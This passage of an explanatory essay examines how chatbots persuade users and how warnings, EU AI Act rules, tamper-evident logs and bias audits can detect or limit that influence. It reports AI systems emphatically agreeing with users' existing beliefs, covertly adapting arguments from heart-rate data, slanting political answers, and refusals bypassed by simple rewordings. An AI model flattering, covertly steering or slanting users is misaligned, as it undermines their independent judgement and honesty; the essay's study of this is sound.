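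The percentage is also calculated from a total that includes some movement that was not persuasion. The AI argued against whatever opinion a person started with, unless that opinion was near the middle of the scale, in which case the direction was random. People who give a strong answer once tend to drift towards a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Suppose that people without a warning moved 8 points, of which 2 were drift, and that a warning reduced the movement by 3 points. The warning would have removed 38 per cent of the movement but 50 per cent of the persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, because both groups drift.

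In the second experiment, a warning that named the direction of persuasion had no detectable advantage over a general warning. The two warnings differed by about a quarter of a point, but the reported test implies a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. That margin is nearly as large as the whole effect of the general warning, so naming the direction could have helped substantially without producing a detectable difference.

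Another possible reason it didn't help is that the chatbot was usually arguing against an opinion the person had just stated, so its side must have been plain within a reply or two. Users of a chatbot with a slight lean don't have that clue, so the direction of the lean would be new information to them, and useful to anyone who wanted to object.

### Labels that name the author

Legislators have more often proposed labels that identify a text as AI-generated. Earlier findings on these labels were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another experiment it describes, the AI label lowered ratings only slightly because the messages suited the reader's personality. But Frantzi and colleagues found that such ratings are a poor guide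 to whether people change their minds.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o and measured how their views changed. Each message supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. In the AI-label group, 94.6 per cent believed the label. In the group with no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

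The messages moved people by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. According to the study's 95 per cent interval, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by at most about 1.7 points, or less than a fifth, compared with no label. The labels therefore informed people but had little or no protective effect.

That isn't necessarily irrational, because learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't make the argument better or worse. The word "expert" may also have made the AI sound more trustworthy and so offset some suspicion. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which few people have firm views, so the labels might work differently on an issue such as abortion.

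### Why some warnings fail

Other disclosures have also done much less than Orchinik and Rand's warning.

| Study | Content of the disclosure | What people were doing | Effect on the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | LLMs can have instructions to persuade and may be selective | Discussing politics with a chatbot | 48 per cent smaller |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | Writing with autocomplete | No reduction |
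| Salvi and colleagues | A warning, and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book | Choosing a book with a chatbot | Slightly smaller, but not significantly |
| *Just the Facts* | The AI will try to persuade you | Discussing a conspiracy belief | No detectable reduction |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model wrote this | Reading a message about a policy | No detectable reduction |

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. In the book experiment, labels and a warning removed about a sixth of blunt persuasion's advantage over listing the sponsored books first, but the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 44 per cent, which is within the range Orchinik and Rand found. Chance is a weaker explanation for the writing experiment, which showed no sign of a large benefit, and for the author labels, where the estimate was precise.

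Wording probably explains part of the rest. Orchinik and Rand's warning gives readers a reason to doubt what they are reading, which a label naming an AI as the author does not, because it suggests that the AI may be leaving out the other side. They based the warning on persuasion knowledge theory, according to which people resist more once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the people in *Just the Facts* also knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

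The type of belief may explain that case. Political questions usually have respectable arguments on both sides, so a reader who suspects a one-sided answer can think of the arguments it left out. But if a chatbot tells a believer in a conspiracy theory that a supposed witness was in another country at the time, that fact is equally relevant whatever the chatbot's purpose. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

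How much a warning helps also depends on the task. People in a political conversation read an argument, think about it and reply, so they have a chance to use the warning. Writers using autocomplete are busy with their own sentences. Bhat and colleagues found in interviews that these writers checked whether they agreed with a suggestion, and a warning about bias doesn't help much if the suggestion seems true. Shoppers have asked for a recommendation and need to choose something, and they may not have another book in mind.

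How researchers measure the outcome could also favour one kind of warning. Orchinik and Rand's participants had rated their opinion shortly before the conversation, so warned people who wanted to resist could repeat roughly the same rating. In the second writing experiment, participants had given their opinions weeks earlier and probably couldn't remember them exactly. The shoppers had no earlier choice to repeat.

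The label and warning on the shopping chatbot made little difference even though its persuasion was obvious, so obviousness doesn't seem to explain when warnings work. Warnings may instead help people who already have an opinion and are in a position to argue back. Researchers could test this by putting the same warning on a debating chatbot, a writing assistant and a shopping chatbot. If this explanation is right, a warning will protect the man who asks a chatbot about the second-homes tax less than it protected Orchinik and Rand's participants, because he has no opinion to defend and thinks he is looking something up.

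### Disclosed defaults and a hidden sensor

Research on nudges offers another reason to judge disclosure by more than whether it weakens an influence. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which medical treatment someone would want if too ill to say, on a form with one option already selected. They told some people about the preselection before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The preselected option still influenced their choices. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, a laboratory experiment on contributions to climate protection, Bruns and colleagues (2018) found that explaining a preselected amount's influence, its purpose, or both did not significantly reduce its effect.

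These results count against Bovens's suspicion that a sign explaining a nudge might spoil it, but they don't show that the disclosure was useless. Someone who keeps a preselected option after learning why it is there may agree with it, or may not care enough to change it. Either way, they could see the other options and choose one. A reader of a slanted chatbot answer can't do the same, because they can't see the answer an even-handed chatbot would have given.

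Disclosure can be even less informative when a system adapts its arguments to the user. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone without saying so. Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read these signals.

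Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensing data. Afterwards the gap was 0.33 points, and their ratings were lower overall. But how far their opinions moved showed no corresponding change. Over the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. One participant knew about the sensing but said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

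With only 24 participants, this is weak evidence that disclosure left the influence intact. The disclosure also always came at the midpoint, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of growing tired or getting used to the chatbot. The participant's remark is still useful because it describes someone who knows that an influence exists and roughly how it works, but can't point to any sentence that would have been different without it. Wei and colleagues suggest, among other things, a setting that actually turns the sensing off while leaving the rest of the service available. People could then refuse the influence without having to detect it.

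### What European law requires

Europe's main legal duty to disclose AI to users is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

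The Commission also published non-binding guidelines. It approved their content on 20 July 2026 but deferred formal adoption until the translations were ready, and these are now on its website. The European Commission (2026) explains that the notice must inform people of the "artificial, non-human nature" of what they are talking to. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. Riskier settings may need reminders, and the Commission's examples include health advice, financial advice and AI companions, but not political questions.

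A notice that a chatbot is an AI doesn't show whether it leans or which way, because the law requires the same notice from leaning and even-handed chatbots. The man with the chatbot has known from the first day that he was talking to an AI, so the notice would add nothing to what he knows. The notice does stop a company from passing a machine off as a person. But the Act's stated aim is broader, to help people avoid relying too much on AI and decide how far to trust it, and they can't adjust for a lean if they don't know its direction or size.

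This duty doesn't cover text completion and recommender systems, because under the guidelines they don't interact directly with people. So the writing assistants that shifted opinions in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment would not need even the basic notice.

Other parts of Article 50 fill few of these gaps:

- Providers must mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. As Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains, the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. The marks show origin, not slant, and users don't normally see them.
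- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters such as politics or health must label it, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that this does not cover a chatbot's reply that only the user sees.
- Organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. They needn't explain why they use it.

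A chatbot that guesses users' moods from heart rate and pupil size might well count as emotion recognition. If it does, a company could give the required notice and still leave its users as puzzled as the participant in Wei and colleagues' study.

The rule that most helps people contest persuasion concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating. Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If a tent shop's agent contacts the woman to negotiate a price, she should learn that it works for the shop. She can then guess how it will try to influence her and knows whom to complain to. But a general-purpose chatbot that describes tents for her appears to be working for her, and she won't learn from the Article 50 notice that a tent maker has paid for the description.

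### Rules for advertisements

That payment falls under consumer law, which Article 50 leaves in place. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the trader makes the payment clear. It also bans search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking. The principle that payment must be disclosed fits the woman's complaint about the tent, but both rules predate today's chatbots, and it is less clear how they apply to an answer that is partly a list of results and partly a piece of writing.

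When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers, and not let them influence those answers. Anthropic said the following month that its chatbot Claude would remain free of advertising.

Users can check whether an advertisement is labelled and separate from the answer above it, but not whether the advertiser's money has affected that answer. Such an effect could be unintended, for instance if a company adjusted its model to increase revenue and the model began to describe advertisers' products more favourably. Labelling and separating advertisements might even make users less likely to suspect this, because they may assume that everything without a label is impartial.

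OpenAI's promise that advertisements won't influence ChatGPT's answers is valuable because it could be proved false. If someone showed that ChatGPT described advertisers' products more favourably than comparable ones, they would have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise. A warning such as "This chatbot may be biased" is much less useful to a critic, because even proof of a strong bias would not contradict it.

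### The costs of warning everyone

Vague warnings may help an operator deflect complaints. If a user complains about a slant, the operator can reply that the warning was on the screen all along. The warning would then work like the open-ended permission that worried Bovens in the case of subliminal images.

Frequent warnings also become less effective. Suppose one answer in twenty is noticeably slanted and every answer carries the same warning. A user who takes the warning seriously will find nothing wrong nineteen times out of twenty, and will probably soon stop reading it. The European Commission mentions this problem, known as banner blindness, as a reason to keep notices proportionate. Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning once, just before a single conversation, so the experiments don't show what effect it would have on the fiftieth reading. The writing experiments' lead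 author suggested a warning with every biased suggestion, which might work if software could pick out the biased ones. Otherwise, the warning would have to appear with every suggestion, several times in a short letter.

People may also heed the warning too much and distrust everything. Every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was trying to persuade, so resisting it was always a success. In ordinary use, the warning would also appear above accurate and balanced answers. If it halved the effect of those too, someone with a mistaken belief about a vaccine would learn half as much from a good explanation.

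The warning seems to have had little effect on people's general trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not significant, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. But people can keep the same general attitude to AI and still discount a particular answer. A better test would give warned and unwarned people a mixture of slanted and balanced answers and see whether the warning helps them tell the two apart. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this, because a warning that makes people equally sceptical of both would protect them from bad answers but also lead them to discount good ones.

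## Records that would let an influence be traced

A warning that a chatbot's answers may favor one side doesn't show whether a particular past answer did. To find out, someone needs a record of what produced that answer. Logging means keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an exchange and the settings behind it.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot in March whether her city should cap rents. The answer opens with how caps can discourage building and covers the benefits for tenants near the end. In June she reads a newspaper article about rent caps, rereads the answer and suspects that it favoured landlords. The table uses invented entries to show the records an examiner would need to test her suspicion.

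| Item | Entry for her question in March | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange | Her question, the answer and the four messages before it | The answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation |
| Model version | The exact version, not only the product's name | The operator may have replaced the model since |
| System prompt | Includes "Stress the importance of housing supply" | It shapes the answer, and she never saw it |
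| Paid or political objectives | A property website pays for each visitor the chatbot sends it | They may explain why an instruction is there |
| Personal data used | A stored note that she is saving to buy a flat | The model may have fitted the answer to her |
| Sources retrieved | Copies of three web pages, one by a landlords' association | The pages may have changed since |
| Experiments | She was in a group that received shorter answers | Other groups may have got a different answer |

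Tracing an influence requires a record of more than the product's name because, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, companies may put a new version of a model behind the same name without announcing it.

### Replaying the question

The examiner asks the March model the tenant's question with all the March settings, then changes one setting at a time. Because the model may answer differently on each attempt, the examiner collects 400 answers for each set of settings and counts how many open with the case against rent caps. These results are invented too.

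| What the examiner changes | Answers that open with the case against caps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Removes the instruction about housing supply | 54% |
| Replaces the three web pages with a more varied set | 60% |
| Removes the note about buying a flat | 68% |
| Takes her out of the experiment | 71% |
| Uses the June model | 69% |

With 400 answers per row, chance could easily produce a gap of about 6 points. The instruction and the web pages therefore made a difference, while the other changes had no detectable effect. The examiner can't switch off the contract with the property website, because it isn't a setting. But if the operator added the instruction a week after signing the contract, the tenant has good reason to ask whether the operator added it because of the contract.

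An examiner who changes one thing at a time can miss a cause. If the instruction and the landlords' web page were each enough to bias the answer, it would stay biased when either one was removed, and neither would appear to have influenced it. The examiner should also remove both together.

The replay shows which settings changed the answer to this one question. Finding out whether the chatbot generally favors one side takes statistical tests across many questions. The replay also doesn't show what a fair answer would be. If most of the evidence counted against rent caps, a careful answer might well begin with that evidence.

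All of this depends on the March model still existing. If the operator has retired it and kept no copy, nobody can run the model named in the record.

### Why the same question gets different answers

An LLM builds an answer by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text and, usually, picking one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero the model should always choose the most likely piece. It should therefore always give the same answer, but *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) reports that repeated requests can still produce different results in practice.

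*The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives one reason. Companies save computing time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally that difference changes which of two closely matched words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. The tenant's answer in March may therefore have depended on how many other people were using the chatbot at that moment, a detail that even a very full record would probably leave out.

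*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found these disturbances negligible for pieces of text to which the model assigns a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The choice to begin with tenants or with landlords could well fall in that middle range.

The number of replays an examiner needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a setting changes the share of answers that open with one side from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of replays of each version is about

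$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If an instruction raises the share from 50 to 90 per cent, 17 replays of each version are enough to detect the change. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 380 replays of each version, and a rise from 50 to 55 per cent takes about 1,560. A tenant typing the question in by hand could run enough replays to detect a large effect, but not a small one.

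Even thousands of replays can't show whether the tenant's answer that day in March would have opened differently without the instruction. They can only give a minimum probability that it would have. With the instruction, 70 per cent of answers opened with the case against caps, and without it 54 per cent did. So at least 16 of every 70 answers that opened with that case, or 23 per cent, would have opened differently without the instruction.

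### Who keeps the records, and who could change them

Only the operator has everything in the first table, and the tenant's complaint is against the operator. Her own copy is also weak evidence. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can easily forge screenshots and edit exported text, and that links for sharing a conversation often lead to a page the company can still change. Courts already receive such material; in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, the plaintiffs submitted complete conversation records.

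A chained hash makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint $h_n$ covers the new record $r_n$ together with the fingerprint before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\, r_n)$$

If the operator deletes the housing-supply instruction in June from the March record, the record's fingerprint will no longer match the stored one. If the operator replaces the stored fingerprint, the next record's fingerprint will no longer match, and so on to the end of the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype with a program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

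An operator that controls the whole log could still alter it and recalculate every fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can detect a complete rewrite without a fingerprint stored somewhere the operator can't alter it. The operator could deposit the latest fingerprint with a regulator every evening without revealing anything about anyone's conversations. Xing and colleagues propose that the user and the operator's server both sign a fingerprint covering the user's whole account, including edited questions and regenerated answers. In a test of their prototype with 21 kilobytes of text, the security data added only 0.9 per cent to the storage.

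A hash chain can't show that a record was true or complete when the operator wrote it. The operator could have logged a harmless system prompt and used a different one. Replaying the question provides a rough check. If 400 replays never produce anything like the answer the tenant saved, something is probably missing from the record.

Much of the record describes the system rather than the tenant. Millions of users may share one system prompt and one model version, so the operator could log these only when they change and keep the log for years without storing anyone's conversations. Users could keep their own conversations. An examiner would then combine the tenant's saved answer with the system prompt and model version in use that day.

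### What users can get hold of

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. ChatGPT also lets users export their conversation histories. Researchers have used both routes by asking people to request their data and donate it.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested them under the GDPR. The files contained the questions and answers, with times and the model used. They also showed when ChatGPT had saved a "memory", a note about the user for later conversations. Of 2,050 memories, only 4 per cent followed an explicit request from the user. About half had psychological content, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. The researchers could trace each memory to the message that had prompted it, so the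 tenant might discover when ChatGPT recorded that she was saving for a flat. To explain the answer about rent caps, she would also need to know which memories the model received with her question.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which collected histories from 300 people in the same way, lists similar contents. Neither study lists system prompts, commercial objectives or experiment groups. The tenant could argue that her experiment group is personal data because it is a fact about her. A system prompt that is the same for everybody probably isn't personal data, so the right of access gives her only the part of the record that she mostly has already.

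Donated chat histories become more useful when researchers pool them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. In a collection that large, a researcher might find other people who asked about rent caps in March and compare the answers they received. But donors are volunteers, and they may leave out or delete the conversations that matter most to them.

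### Finding patterns without reading conversations

An operator can search its own logs for patterns without having staff read them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues did this in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) with 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a tool that *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced. AI models read the conversations, and people see only summaries of groups of them.

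The study looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model first filtered out conversations where this was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and described what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates of severe cases.

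| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Most common pattern in moderate and severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Claude agreed emphatically with what the user already thought |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Claude passed judgement on somebody's character |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Claude wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with roughly 5 per cent of those about society and culture and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

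The study mostly measured potential harm. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Signs of a distorted action, such as regret over sending a message Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as minimums, because people may never notice the distortion or return to mention it.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements against their own values. But people who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief still gave above-average ratings, so an operator that relied on complaints would miss these cases.

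This method is better at finding conspicuous cases than a slight lean. Opus rated one conversation at a time, and the tenant's answer might look reasonable on its own. If Opus has the same lean as the model it is rating, it may also mistake a slanted answer for a balanced one. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and doesn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

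The study also shows how deleting logs limits later research. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers had to look for a trend in conversations that users had rated. Moderate and severe cases became more common in that sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to a change in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of people who leave ratings.

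In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each use the same tool to analyse about 250,000 conversations with their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). The groups saw only categories and percentages, and were free to publish results inconvenient for the company. Anthropic reports that badly worded questions can lead to misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations.

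### What the AI Act requires

The EU's main logging duty doesn't reach most chatbots. Article 12 of the AI Act requires only high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so a campaign's chatbot might have to keep logs. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people ask it about rent caps. The duty depends on the system's intended purpose, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that favors one side by accident. An operator with a secret political purpose is unlikely to declare it, and would then have no declared reason to keep the logs that could expose it.

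Article 12 is also vague about what must be recorded. It requires records of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but sets out a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention system prompts or commercial objectives.

The European Commission's AI Office has a newer power that may prove more useful. It can order an operator to give it access to a system, explain the system, and keep whatever data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to put the Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include the best-known chatbots.

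However, the order has to concern a duty under the Act. For a general chatbot, the relevant rules are mainly the disclosure duties in Article 50 and the ban on certain harmful forms of manipulation, and a slight lean in its answers may break neither. An order also can't recover records the operator has already deleted.

### What no log contains

Even a perfect log would show what the chatbot told the tenant, but not how the answer affected her. An examiner can replay only the chatbot's half of the conversation. The entry for experiments can help researchers estimate the average effect on users. If the operator gave randomly chosen users a different system prompt, a researcher could survey both groups and compare their opinions.

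Omissions are also hard to trace from a log, which can list the three web pages the model retrieved but not the tenants' association page it never looked for. Replaying a conversation with and without an instruction can reveal some omissions. If answers mention protection from eviction 80 per cent of the time without the instruction and 10 per cent of the time with it, the instruction is suppressing the point. But if the model's training left the point out, it will be absent from every replay, and someone has to know the subject well enough to notice that it is missing.

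The most complete records are also the most dangerous to keep. Among the 80 people in Dash and colleagues' study, 35 per cent had information about their health in ChatGPT's memory. A log that attached such information to every answer would give hackers, employers or police a detailed account of a person's worries. Erasing the content after a set time reduces the danger, and *aiAuthZ* shows how to do this without breaking the hash chain. The chain still proves that an exchange took place, but a user who becomes suspicious after that can't replay it.

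An operator could also use the records to learn how to persuade people better. A log that links each argument to the user's personal data and later remarks would show which arguments work on whom, and the operator could train its next model on that log. Logging only the settings and letting users keep the conversations would make this harder. But many operators already store the conversations, so refusing to log the settings would protect users very little and would mainly keep the settings from the examiner.

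## Audits that measure which way a system leans

Outsiders can check whether a chatbot leans one way by asking it many questions and comparing its answers, without access to the operator's records. A systematic test like this, run by someone other than the individual user, is called an audit. An audit of outputs examines what the system writes, while an audit of effects examines whether using the system changes what people think or choose.

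Audits of a chatbot's outputs and audits of its effects on users can give different results. If a chatbot strongly favors one side of a debate about a tax that hardly any of its users ask about, only an audit of outputs will find the lean. Answers that always leave out a point the auditors have never heard of may look balanced even though they shift readers' opinions.

### Paired requests

In a paired-prompt test, the auditor sends two requests that differ only in the side they take. One might ask for a letter supporting the second-homes tax and the other for a letter opposing it. If the chatbot writes three paragraphs for the first and a few bullet points for the second, it has treated the two sides unequally. The auditor can show this without deciding who is right about the tax.

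Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit of two of the company's own models and four competing ones. The audit used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, for tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and gave a pair a high score for even-handedness if the two answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence.

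| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed about politics, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's score may not reflect what people get from ChatGPT. Anthropic now runs such tests before each launch, and in 2026 it reported 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

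These percentages measure how equally a model treated the two sides, but not which side got the better answer when the two differed. A model that always gave conservatives the weaker answer in the unequal pairs could get the same score as one that gave each side the weaker answer half the time. Anthropic published its requests and grading instructions, so someone else could work out the direction. The test also reveals little about the man with the chatbot, who asks what the tax would do rather than requesting a letter for or against it.

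OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which ask about each of 100 topics in five ways, from emotionally liberal through neutral to emotionally conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the most conservative one begins by claiming that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded every answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. Answers counted as biased if they covered one side more fully, presented political opinions as the model's own, inflamed or dismissed the user's view, or refused to engage without good reason.

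The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). Most of the bias appeared in answers to emotional questions, and strongly liberal questions produced more of it than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias.

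That figure is so low partly because most answers have nothing to do with politics. If 2 per cent of answers were political, the same estimate would mean that up to 0.5 per cent of the political answers were biased. More seriously, the grader judged one answer at a time, so it could miss a lean that shows only across many answers.

### Real accounts and developer access

Both companies tested requests that gave no information about the user, but chatbots can adapt their answers to what they know about a user. Auditors can test for this by having software play different users. One simulated user might mention a farm and another a university job before both ask the same question about the tax. If everything else is the same, a consistent difference between the answers must come from that detail. Simulated users can also carry on long conversations, which Anthropic's test did not include. But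 they behave as their designers imagine people behave, and a new account has none of the memories that a chatbot builds up over months.

The Princeton researchers who studied ChatGPT's memory avoided that problem by using real people's accounts. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes their first audit, which took place just before the American midterm elections. A browser extension asked each question through the accounts of 160 users in five states with close Senate races, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much the answers varied when the memory setting stayed the same. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of each answer, with no indication of whether memory had been on.

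Turning memory on changed the slant by 0.12 SD (about a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale) more than this ordinary variation. On average, the answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's party. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and attributed the slant to what the answers emphasised.

The results are preliminary, and an audit of a chatbot can go out of date within two weeks. When the researchers repeated this one about a week after the election, some results had changed. Before the election, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to people seeking voting advice. Afterwards, CITP Blog reports, it named a better match in 34 of 616. Some of that increase may be due to the new wording, since the extension now asked whom people should have voted for. The sources also changed, because 78 per cent of the voting-advice questions before the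 election got answers that cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and none did afterwards.

Auditors can get very different results if they test a model through the developer interface, which other companies use to build the model into their products. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a test by Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. Convovo asked two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent.

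The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple rewordings got past the refusals and produced largely the same choices, and that these preferences could also affect more general conversations.

Each of them has a point, because a forced choice can reveal the direction of a lean but exaggerates its size. A model that rates one party's candidate very slightly higher in every race will choose that party every time. Parikh's finding about how the models looked for information may be more useful. ChatGPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for those on immigration, taxes and crime. ChatGPT also sometimes looked up the Democrat but not the Republican, which could tilt its answer.

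### People and AI models as judges

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, measured slant by asking the public to judge it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs without knowing which model wrote which. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports the results of 180,126 such judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and they saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford GSB, people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Briefly instructing the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans.

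Asking people from both parties helps to separate the slant of an answer from the politics of the person judging it. If only Republicans had seen a slant towards the Democrats, their own politics might have explained it. People might still miss the slant in ordinary use, because these readers knew what to look for and could compare two answers side by side.

People can also mistake an accurate but unwelcome answer for a biased one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reduced this risk by choosing questions whose answers depend mostly on values.

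AI judges are cheaper and more consistent than human graders. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92 per cent of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The judges' disagreement over such pairs especially affected Llama 4's scores.

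Two AI judges may also agree because they make the same mistake. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left material but only 2 per cent of far-right material. A judge that classes neutral text as slightly left-leaning may rate a slightly right-leaning answer as neutral.

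How much the judges' errors matter depends on the audit's design. In the Princeton audit, the same judges rated answers produced with memory on and off, so an error that affected both equally would cancel out in the comparison. The same error would remain in OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI rates each answer against a fixed standard.

### Measuring effects on people

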